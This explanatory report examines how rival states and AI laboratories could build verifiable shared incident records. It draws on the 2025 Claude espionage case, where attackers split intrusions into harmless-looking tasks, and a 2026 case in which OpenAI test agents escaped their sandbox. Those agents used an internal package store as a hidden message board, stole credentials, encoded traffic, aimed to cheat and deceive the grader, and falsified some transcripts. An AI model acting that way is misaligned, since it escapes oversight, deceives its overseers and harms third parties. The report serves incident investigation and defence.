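# Shared incident records for AI failures between rival states and laboratories

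## What do rivals need to agree on after an AI failure?

A shared incident record is evidence about an AI system's failure that parties on opposite sides of the failure can each check for themselves. It is built from incident telemetry, which computers record automatically while the system runs and investigators can later use to reconstruct what the system did. As of December 2026, no rival states have a shared telemetry system of this kind. The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents in September 2026, but the messages sent through it could be false.

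Suppose a health ministry announces that an AI agent from a laboratory in a rival country has damaged its hospital network. It says the agent got into a server and deleted part of a database, leaving pharmacists in eleven hospitals unable to read prescriptions for nine hours. The laboratory replies that it was testing agents that night, but that the tests ran in a closed environment and none of its agents accessed a hospital's systems. Neither side has seen the other's evidence, which is on the ministry's servers and in the laboratory's logs.

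An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run code, browse or send messages over many steps. The operator is whoever runs the agent, here the laboratory. The affected party is the hospital network, whose systems the agent allegedly touched. While the agent works, the software around the model can save a transcript, an ordered record of the agent's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The written reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text the model produces before it acts, and it may not reflect everything that drives the action. The weights are the learned numbers that define the model, and anyone who has them can run it. The activations are the temporary numbers the model computes from its weights and input each time it produces a piece of text. They are lost unless someone saves them or repeats the computation.

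### Four questions, and who holds the evidence

An inquiry into the hospital case has to establish whether the event happened, in what order things occurred, which system and operator caused it, and why the system acted as it did. Different people hold the evidence on each point, and a party can concede one point while disputing another.

The affected party holds almost all the proof of the damage. The hospital network has its server logs, its backups, what remains of the database and the staff who spent the night phoning doctors. The laboratory has none of this. From outside, a botched software update can look much like an intrusion, and the ministry could present it as one.

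Establishing the order of events depends on accurate clocks. Suppose the hospital's log records the database failing at 02:14, and the laboratory later produces a transcript showing that its agent first connected to an outside server at 02:16. If both clocks were right, the database failed before the agent could have reached it. If the hospital's clock was three minutes slow, the database failed at 02:17, and the agent could have caused the failure. Each party can doubt the other's timestamps. The network carriers and cloud companies whose machines lay between them may also have timestamps, and may have less of a stake in the answer.

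Tying the damage to a particular system is harder, because neither side's records are enough alone. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap for agents that depend on a vendor, a company that hosts a model and lets customers use it over the internet. The affected party can see hostile actions, source accounts and network traffic, but cannot tell from them which vendor, session or customer was behind the actions. The vendor has detailed logs for each customer account, but it sees only the calls to its model, not the agent's tools or its actions in the outside world. A complaint from a stranger also gives the vendor no quick way to find the right session among the many running at once. In the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face, the victim and OpenAI each investigated their own half of the event before they connected their inquiries. In the hospital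 case, the laboratory runs its own agent on its own model, so it holds both the model's logs and the tools' logs, which makes the system responsible easier to identify but also easier to conceal.

Chocron and colleagues think ordinary investigators can already trace single incidents, though slowly, by combining platform records, infrastructure logs and legal process. Their faster method assumes that the vendor searches its logs faithfully, and it does not cover a vendor that colludes. That assumption is fair among companies under one legal system, but the health ministry would be asking the laboratory it accuses to search the logs, in a country whose courts have no obligation to the ministry.

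The two governments' response may depend on why the agent acted as it did. The ministry is dealing with an attack if the laboratory ordered the intrusion, but with an accident if the agent strayed out of a badly built test. Xiao (2026) warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that distrustful governments may have too little time and information to tell the two apart, and may retaliate against an accident. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes starting with designated emergency contact points between the relevant agencies.

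The operator holds nearly all the evidence on this last point. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into system factors such as training and standing instructions, contextual factors such as the task, the tools or a malicious web page, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. To identify the cause, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools. Public incident databases seldom contain this material, because contributions are voluntary and developers usually leave out sensitive information, including the chain of thought. The chain of thought can also be unreliable evidence. The paper cites an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed its plan to cheat on a coding evaluation, but also a finding that penalising such reasoning in training can produce models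 that hide the behaviour.

### Why neither side can take the other's word

The laboratory has reasons to conceal a failure, since admitting it could bring lawsuits, sanctions and the loss of a product. The people who would face those consequences also control the transcript. They may sincerely believe that no failure occurred if their monitoring missed the agent's escape.

The ministry has reasons to exaggerate or fabricate. Blaming a foreign agent for a failed hospital network is more comfortable than admitting that nobody had updated a server, and a government that already wants sanctions against its rival may welcome a reason to impose them. The ministry also controls the damaged machines, so its technicians could add or delete log entries.

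A laboratory accused by a ministry would deny the charge whether or not it was guilty, so the ministry learns nothing from the denial. The laboratory learns nothing from the accusation either, because an honest ministry and a dishonest one would both make it. This harms honest parties at least as much as liars, and honest parties have the most to gain from evidence that a liar could not produce.

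Either side may also use the inquiry to spy. The ministry's experts could reasonably argue that they need the weights because only tests on the actual model will show why it acted as it did, and then take a copy of the laboratory's most valuable asset. The laboratory's experts could ask for complete network logs and learn from them how to break into a hospital. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists similar risks in joint safety research, which may expose sensitive information, improve the rival's AI, or let someone plant a backdoor (a concealed means of access) in jointly built systems. Investigating a live failure would probably come closer to exposing secrets than most research does. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues also conclude that verification methods and shared protocols, both of which an incident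 record relies on heavily, may be among the better subjects for rivals to work on together.

This suspicion already exists. Xiao recounts that China's national vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, and that the Chinese technology company Alibaba then banned Claude internally. Meanwhile, American officials were considering extra security reviews of Chinese models.

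### Authenticity, access and meaning

Even when both sides offer data, they can disagree about whether the data are authentic, who may see them, and what they mean. A measure that resolves one of these disagreements may not help with the other two.

Cryptography helps most with authenticity. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. It changes if someone alters even one letter of a transcript, but it does not by itself reveal the contents. If an outsider could guess the contents and test each guess against the hash, the owner mixes in random data before computing it. A digital signature is a code that shows which key holder issued a record and that nobody has altered it since. A commitment is a hash that the owner hands over now, which binds them to data they may reveal later. If the laboratory had given a neutral party a hash of its transcripts every morning, it could produce the transcript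 for the night in question a month later, and anyone could recompute the hash to check that the laboratory had not rewritten the file since handing over the hash.

Committing to a transcript does not make it true. A laboratory can fabricate a transcript and commit to it immediately afterwards, or it can leave out the transcript of the agent that caused the failure. The volume of data is also a problem. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, recommends collecting message histories, execution logs and as much as possible of the text available to the model throughout the agent's run. It also lists reducing that volume, while keeping the information safe from tampering, among the problems that still need research.

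Rivals may quarrel over access to data even when nobody doubts its accuracy. The laboratory may offer a transcript with its standing instructions to the model blacked out, or let three named engineers read it in a locked room. The ministry may refuse to release logs that contain patients' names. Each restriction has an honest justification, but a party with something to hide would ask for the same restrictions.

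Rivals also need to agree on what the transcript means. Both sides could accept it as genuine, read all of it, and still disagree about a passage in the chain of thought, shortly before the deletion, where the agent concludes that the hospital server is probably part of the test. The laboratory might call this an innocent mistake. The ministry might call it recklessness, or suspect that the sentence does not reflect what drove the action. A digital signature on the transcript would not help settle which of them is right.

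### Anthropic's accusation of November 2025

In the best-known real accusation of this type, the roles were reversed, and the accuser held the model's logs. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic's full account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes how the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms, broke the intrusions into tasks that looked harmless individually, and had the company's programming agent, Claude Code, carry them out, mostly with ordinary open-source hacking tools. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It added that Claude often overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes made up data, such as credentials that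 did not work.

Anthropic published no transcripts and named no victims. It code-named the culprit GTG-1002 and stated "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. A New York Times story, which ran in The Star as *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), noted that the company had not disclosed how it identified the hackers.

Security researchers wanted evidence they could test. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of the computers they worked from, which other organisations can search for in their own logs. Anthropic's report contained none, so defenders could not find out whether they too had been victims. In the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its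 tech to automate cyber attacks*, Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender complained of bold claims without verifiable evidence, and in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* the researcher Kevin Beaumont also objects to the lack of indicators. SC Media listed other evidence that would have strengthened the account, including statements from the affected organisations, confirmation by a government agency and validation by outside researchers, but granted that its absence did not show the claims to be false.

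Critics also questioned Anthropic's motive for the disclosure. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, argued that it advertised the power of the product. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told an American senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules bent to a company's own advantage, were manipulating him. LeCun also had a stake, because Meta competed with Anthropic.

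The criticism applies more to some parts of the account than to others. Anthropic was well placed to know that Claude had done the work, since the sessions ran through accounts on its own service. It was much less able to know who controlled those accounts, and it published the least about that. It also made at least one error about its own data. Its web summary of the report first said the attack made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the day after publication to thousands of requests, often several per second. The two rates differ by a factor of hundreds, and the public had no log to check them against.

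*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records China's response. Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics, called the accusation groundless and without evidence, and said that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law. The BBC reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington denied involvement. Nobody could check China's reply either. On the central question of who had controlled the accounts, Anthropic had published nothing specific that China could have rebutted.

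The missing indicators did exist. A month later, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, testified that the company had shared technical indicators with its partners. His testimony is in the hearing printed as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). So part of the quarrel was about who had access to the indicators. Anthropic may have had good reasons to limit access, since attackers can also learn from published indicators what the defenders have noticed. But evidence that only the accuser's partners have seen cannot persuade the accused, or a neutral country deciding between them. Graham also told the committee that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, describes the same campaign as "suspected state-sponsored"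 and does not explain whether the softer wording reflects a change of mind.

China has made accusations in the same way. In October 2025, a few weeks before Anthropic's announcement, its Ministry of State Security alleged that the US National Security Agency had used 42 types of cyber weapon against the National Time Service Center, which generates China's standard time. The ministry said it had evidence but did not provide it in its post, Fortune (2025) noted. In September 2026, three American agencies accused Chinese AI developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. AP (2026) reported that Beijing hit back the next day.

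## What must be logged, judging by the 2026 breach of Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For several days, each company investigated its own half of the event without knowing about the other's. Both later published detailed accounts, so outsiders can compare the operator's records with the affected party's. The two companies cooperated, and OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so rivals would need at least the records these two needed, and probably more.

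### Two investigations of one event

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described more than 17,000 recorded events and attributed them to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model drove the agents. It could have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company had reported the intrusion to the police but could not name a culprit.

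Eleven days later, Hugging Face published a reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, which Schneier reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

The core of this record came from a machine that Hugging Face did not own. The agents had used an outside code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, as their base. Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion, and matched them with the company's own. According to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents took 4,914 of their actions, or 28 percent, on 9 and 10 July, before they entered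 Hugging Face's production systems, so the company's own servers could have recorded few of those. Another victim might find such a machine already wiped, or in a country that refuses access to it.

Hugging Face's staff had the logs but could not read all of them. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a plain search found only a quarter of the passwords and keys that a search of the decoded data found, noze reports. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained many real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside company. A government that relied on a rival's hosted model for this work could be blocked in the same way.

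OpenAI's agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of test problems that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. On 17 July, after reading about the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but nobody yet connected it to the intrusion. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own investigators knew an intruder had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this the best detail of the story.

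Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found two more matches, the network name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

The companies connected their investigations by comparing some credentials, a server name and an account name. Neither had to show the other a transcript, a prompt or the weights. But the comparison began only because OpenAI made a request that revealed it was holding someone else's passwords. A laboratory that expected sanctions from a rival government might have consulted its lawyers first and then kept quiet. Schneier expects that the same breach by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

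### Where the accounts agree and differ

OpenAI published its technical report in August. The table sets its times, in UTC unless noted, beside those from Hugging Face's July reconstruction.

| Event | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest activity on record | 9 July, 02:28 | 20 April, 07:59 |
| First command with full privileges on the outside sandbox | 9 July, 04:01 | 9 July, 11:34 |
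| Entry into Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | 11 July, 04:38 |
| Administrator-level access across several groups of machines | 11 July, 22:43 | Around midnight on 11 July, no time zone given |
| Last activity against Hugging Face | 13 July, 14:14 | 13 July |

The companies agree on the day the agents entered and the day the intrusion ended. They also agree that the agents were looking for material to help them cheat on the test. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be, because Hugging Face took its description of the escape from OpenAI's first public statement, and OpenAI could read Hugging Face's timeline before finishing its own. Two rivals could avoid this problem if each gave a neutral party a commitment to its timeline, such as a cryptographic hash, before reading the other's.

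The two companies' accounts differ on when commands first ran in the outside sandbox. OpenAI puts the first command of any kind at 08:30 on 9 July, and the first with full privileges three hours later. Hugging Face recovered a command with full privileges from 04:01. A time-zone error probably doesn't explain the gaps, since it would normally shift times by whole hours and these are about four and a half and seven and a half hours. OpenAI's records may miss the earliest commands, or the companies may have used different standards for counting an event as confirmed. Neither published account settles the question. The discrepancy matters little between friendly companies, but a government looking for a reason to reject its rival's logs could cite a gap of seven and a half hours.

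Their descriptions of the damage also differ. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches in its source code. OpenAI reports that on 13 July its agents modified a private code repository and proposed a change, but that nobody merged the change and the branch no longer exists. These statements may both be true if Hugging Face's reviewers examined the code as it stood afterwards, while OpenAI traced what its agents did at the time. OpenAI also reports that its agents downloaded four private code repositories. In its summary, Hugging Face focuses on customers' content and reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets.

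Some facts were available to only one company. Only OpenAI could identify the two models involved (GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that carried out most of the breach) and trace their behaviour back through their training. Hugging Face was the only company that could check that its published software was intact and that the agents had read an internal database without writing to it. It could also check from its network records that they had not copied that database in bulk. People would have had little reason to believe the same assurances from OpenAI.

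Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts both changed over time. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its statement of how long the intrusion lasted. The whole recovered campaign took four and a half days, of which about two and a half were inside Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI disclosed at the end of July that the agents had also used accounts on four other public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). Willison's timeline, drawn from OpenAI's conference talk in early August, dates the agents' first files in a shared store to 8 May, but the technical report moves the first such file back to 20 April. OpenAI also told Reuters that the news agency's report on the breach contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them, according to Gridinsoft's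 *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*.

Honest investigators often revise their accounts. A suspicious reader can take each revision as evidence of a lie unless the underlying records are available to show why a figure changed.

### Warnings that nobody connected

OpenAI had at least three chances to notice the problem before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. All involved Artifactory, an internal store from which agents fetched software packages. OpenAI meant to keep separate test runs isolated, but agents in different runs had discovered that they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory.

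On 26 May, agents used the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed one of them using the message board. The same day, agents in another workload used other people's credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

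The third warning came on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked the store out of service. This time the responders found an unauthorised user and signs that agents had taken control of the store. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. Responders had identified a message board eight days earlier, but the leaders of the incident response still did not grasp that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

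OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It estimates that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own estimate, made when it already knew what to look for. At the time of the breach, the company mostly used such monitoring on coding agents and not on research runs.

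Hugging Face had a smaller version of the same problem. While the intrusion was under way, several layers of its security software raised signals, but nobody gave them a high enough priority or connected them.

In all of these cases the data existed, but no record carried one team's conclusion to the next. An inquiry has to recover those conclusions as well as the data, because whether a government treats an escape as misfortune or negligence may depend on what the operator's staff knew on 27 June.

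### Which records an inquiry needs

Ezell and colleagues offer a way to decide which records matter, based on their three kinds of cause: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's habits to the final error. System factors include the scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools. Cognitive errors, the causes closest to the harm, are failures to observe, understand, decide well or carry out a decision. The paper uses these terms for visible flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind.

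The July breach fits the scheme fairly well. The system factors were that OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and that some training runs had rewarded agents for exploring outside their assigned task. The context included tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 problems, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The cognitive errors look more like bad decision-making than a failure to understand, because OpenAI found agents writing openly in their chains of thought about deceiving the automated grader.

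Each of these explanations is a hypothesis, and the paper matches hypotheses to the records that could test them. User prompts are relevant to context, and scaffolding logs are relevant to system factors. The chain of thought, the agent's actions, and details such as timestamps and identifiers are relevant to all three kinds of cause.

The scheme, though, relies on a developer handing its material to an investigator on request, and it focuses on finding causes. Rivals also have to establish that the event happened and who was responsible. Judging by the July breach, an incident record should also include four things that the paper does not list separately: network connections, messages between agents, staff decisions, and the affected party's own logs.

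| Record | What it helps to establish | What investigators lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and configuration | Which system acted, and under what safeguards | The ability to run the same system again |
| Operator and agent identity | Who is responsible, and which run did what | Any way to separate one agent from hundreds |
| Prompts | Whether anybody ordered the action | The best evidence for telling an attack from an accident |
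| Chain of thought | What the agent was apparently trying to do | Clues to purpose beyond the commands themselves |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent did, in what order, and what worked | The difference between an attempt and a success |
| Network connections | Whether and when the agent reached the affected party | A check on the transcript from outside the agent |
| Credentials used | Whether two sets of records concern one event | The quickest link between strangers' logs |
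| Messages between agents | How separate runs came to act together | The origin of knowledge an agent seems to have from nowhere |
| Human interventions | What staff knew, and what they did about it | The basis for judging negligence |
| The affected party's logs | Whether harm occurred, and how much | Everything about the damage except the operator's word |

A model's name alone would not be enough for the first of these. The agents in July ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. OpenAI later found in an experiment that agents' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standing instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product. An inquiry that tested the public version of GPT-5.6 might therefore have wrongly concluded that the model would never carry out such an attack. Ezell and colleagues want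 operators to record the exact version, the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies between runs. They also want a log of every change to the training data, the learning method and the scaffolding, so that investigators can see whether a recent update introduced the fault.

Logged prompts matter most where governments suspect each other. OpenAI's agents were told to break into software, but only the software in the test. If a laboratory's agents entered a foreign ministry's network, the ministry would know that they had used real attack techniques, but without the prompts it could not tell that they had been assigned something else. The prompts would not convince a ministry that thinks the laboratory wrote them afterwards, but their absence would make matters worse.

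Other records can't easily replace the chain of thought. Hugging Face had only the agents' commands, and inferred from them that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Outside reviewers who read the agents' reasoning reached a somewhat different view of the motive.

Records of tool calls need to include the results as well as the commands. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face added that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud systems carried a setting that simulates the action without performing it. The affected party could, in good faith, publish a list of commands without their settings or results, which would make the agents appear to be trying to wreck the company.

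An agent may also interfere with the record of its own actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Either way, the transcript should not be the only record of what an agent did. Network equipment that the agent cannot alter can at least record when a connection opened, where it went, and how much data it carried.

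Messages between agents can explain events that no single transcript can. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board, where agents in other runs could pick them up. An investigator who had only one of the later transcripts would see an agent using a credential with no apparent source, and might reasonably suspect that a person had supplied it. The messages are also easy to miss, because the agents wrote many of them as folder names. An operator that logged only the contents of files would have lost those messages.

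The records of human decisions should contain the time of each alert, who assessed it, what they concluded, and whether they stopped the run. OpenAI's report gives much of this for 27 June and 5 July, though not the reasoning of the staff who let the first run continue. The same log should cover clean-up, so that anyone who later examines the systems can tell the agents' traces from the responders'. On 20 July, for example, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

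### Telling one agent from another

The outside reviewers counted about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. From outside they looked like a single intruder moving between short-lived machines, and Hugging Face's July summary refers to them in the singular, as "the agent".

OpenAI also had trouble telling the runs apart. Until early July, many research runs logged in to Artifactory with the same shared credential, so Artifactory's login records could not by themselves identify which run had written a note. OpenAI then removed the credential from new runs. According to Willison's timeline, the agents found a way to send messages without logging in, which left even less to trace.

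The agents gave themselves names, but these are poor evidence. One called itself PHASEONE10841, and another agent with the same task later took a similar name. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and didn't learn that it was a name until their third visit to OpenAI. An agent can also change its name or borrow another's.

The operator has to provide an identifier for each run. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing every log with timestamps, anonymised codes for the user and the session, location data, and a code for the model or component that produced the entry. In the July breach, this would mean that the operator gives each run a unique number before the agent starts and links it to the model version, the settings and the employee in charge. Software outside the agent's control would add the number to every tool call, network connection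 and login. Each run would also need its own credentials, since a shared password undoes much of the benefit.

Run numbers do little directly for the affected party. An agent that has escaped has no reason to announce its number to the servers it enters, and the July agents reached Hugging Face through an outside machine and a chain of public services. Hugging Face could see addresses and stolen credentials but no identifier. The number helps the operator find the run quickly once somebody brings it a credential, an address or a time. An operator that numbers its runs also cannot easily claim that it does not know which one was responsible.

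### What the law obliges operators to keep

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a general legal duty to keep such logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially. They must also help the provider (the company that develops the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor it. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Other laws, especially those on data protection, can change this period.

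These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

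Even then, they would probably not reach a case like the one in July. A cybersecurity test of an unreleased model is not among the listed high-risk uses, and Article 2 excludes research and testing done before a system goes on the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether a test that escapes onto the internet still counts as a laboratory test. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which rival states would worry about most.

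Article 12 lists specific log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Logs for these systems must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. For every other high-risk system, the developer has to work out which events are relevant, so an operator could comply without saving a chain of thought or a message between agents.

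The Act lets the competent authorities in Europe demand these logs from a provider, but a hospital or ministry outside the Union would have to persuade one of those authorities to demand them on its behalf.

Separate rules require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, which asks for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and a root cause analysis. How much anyone can reconstruct depends on what the operator chose to save months earlier.

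### A minimal record or a full one

An operator could try to satisfy an inquiry with a minimal record. This would have one line for each action outside the model, listing the time, run number, model version, kind of tool, network destination, a hash of any credential the agent used, and whether the action succeeded. It would also include the staff's decisions. A full record would add the prompts, the chain of thought, the complete text of tool calls and results, the messages between agents, and a stored copy of the model and its environment.

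The minimal record needs little storage. If each line took 500 bytes, all 17,613 actions that Hugging Face recovered would fit into about nine megabytes. An operator running tens of thousands of agents would generate far more, but could still afford to store the records for years.

Reading the full record may cost more than storing it. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI searched millions of transcripts from past training and testing. The operator also has to keep the model, since investigators may need to run it again. After the breach, OpenAI stopped using its research model and moved the saved versions into restricted storage, which meant giving up a research asset as well as paying to store it.

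The full transcript and the minimal record differ even more in what they expose. A full transcript of a cybersecurity test contains working attack methods and the contents of other people's files, and it shows in detail how the laboratory trains and tests its models. The minimal record still reveals which outside services a laboratory uses and how many agents it runs, for example. The affected party also has secrets to protect. Hugging Face removed live credentials and internal server names from what it published.

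The minimal record might have been enough to link the two halves of the event, and sooner than they were actually linked. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents posted Hugging Face production credentials to the message board at 05:04 UTC on 11 July, five days before Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach. If Hugging Face had published hashes of the stolen credentials on 16 July, OpenAI or any other laboratory could have compared them with the credentials its agents had handled and found a match that day. Publishing the hashes would have revealed little, because long random keys are practically impossible to guess from their hashes. Network destinations would have been less useful, because OpenAI's staff and agents had ordinary reasons to connect to Hugging Face. Comparing hashes works only if the operator logs credentials in readable form, and the July agents encoded many of theirs.

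The minimal record would not explain why the agents carried out the breach. It contains no order to attack, but nothing in it rules one out. A ministry that received only this record would know that a laboratory's agents had entered its network but not whether anyone had told them to, which is what it would most need to know at that point.

Operators should therefore keep the full record and exchange the minimal one first. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which incident reports contain redacted logs and public documentation, while developers keep the complete material for investigators who ask for it. Developers would keep this material for a default period and extend it when an investigation begins. The period would be longer from the start for agents with access to risky tools or tasks.

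Logs must be kept by default for long enough that they still exist when a breach is discovered. The paper gives the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. If OpenAI had deleted its research logs after 30 days, then by 20 July, when it made the connection, it would have lost everything from before 20 June, including the first file of 20 April, the first message in May and the warning of 26 May. Keeping logs for six months would have preserved all of these, but would not be enough for an intruder who stays hidden for a year. An operator that fears what its logs contain also has reason to delete them as soon as the law allows.

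## How does nuclear-test monitoring turn shared signals into evidence?

Hugging Face and OpenAI could reconstruct the July breach only after each had shown the other some of its records. Governments that watch for secret nuclear tests depend less on such disclosure, because an underground explosion also shakes the ground in other countries. Rival states have pooled their recordings of these tremors for decades, so test monitoring is probably the closest working precedent for a shared incident record.

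The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. By February 2026, 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it. It cannot enter into force until all 44 states on a list of countries that had reactors in the 1990s ratify it, and nine of them have not. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, therefore still operates as a preparatory commission. It already runs the treaty's worldwide sensor network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), and the International Data Centre (IDC), which processes the data and sends them to member states.

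### The network

The planned monitoring network has 337 facilities, including 321 stations that use four technologies and 16 laboratories. The CTBTO (2026) counted 307 certified facilities in February.

| Technology | Planned stations | What the stations record |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Vibrations in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |
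| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80, of which 40 also measure noble gases | Radioactive particles and gases |

The primary seismic stations send data continuously, while the auxiliary ones send it when the IDC asks. The whole network sends about 36 gigabytes a day to Vienna, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025). The country responsible for a station owns and operates it, under the authority of the CTBTO's secretariat, and the treaty provides for procedures to authenticate the data.

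### From a tremor to a bulletin

Wind, surf and traffic keep the ground moving, so software has to pick out sudden changes from constant noise. The standard method divides a short-term average of the signal's strength, taken over the last second or so, by a long-term average, taken over roughly the last minute. The software records a detection when this ratio passes a set threshold. Suppose the ground at a quiet station has been moving by 2 nanometres on average, and in the last second it moves by 10. The ratio is 5, so a station with a threshold of 4 would record a detection. The same wave would not trigger a detection at a noisy coastal station where the ground normally moves by 20 nanometres. A lower threshold catches smaller explosions but also produces more false alarms.

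The CTBTO explains that the software stores attributes of each detection, such as its arrival time, amplitude, frequency and direction. The software then has to work out which arrivals at different stations came from the same event, when more than 100 detectable earthquakes occur on a typical day. To locate an event, it guesses the latitude, longitude, depth and starting time, and uses tables of travel times to predict when the waves should reach each station. It searches for the guess that best fits the observed arrivals, and the remaining mismatch helps show how uncertain the location is.

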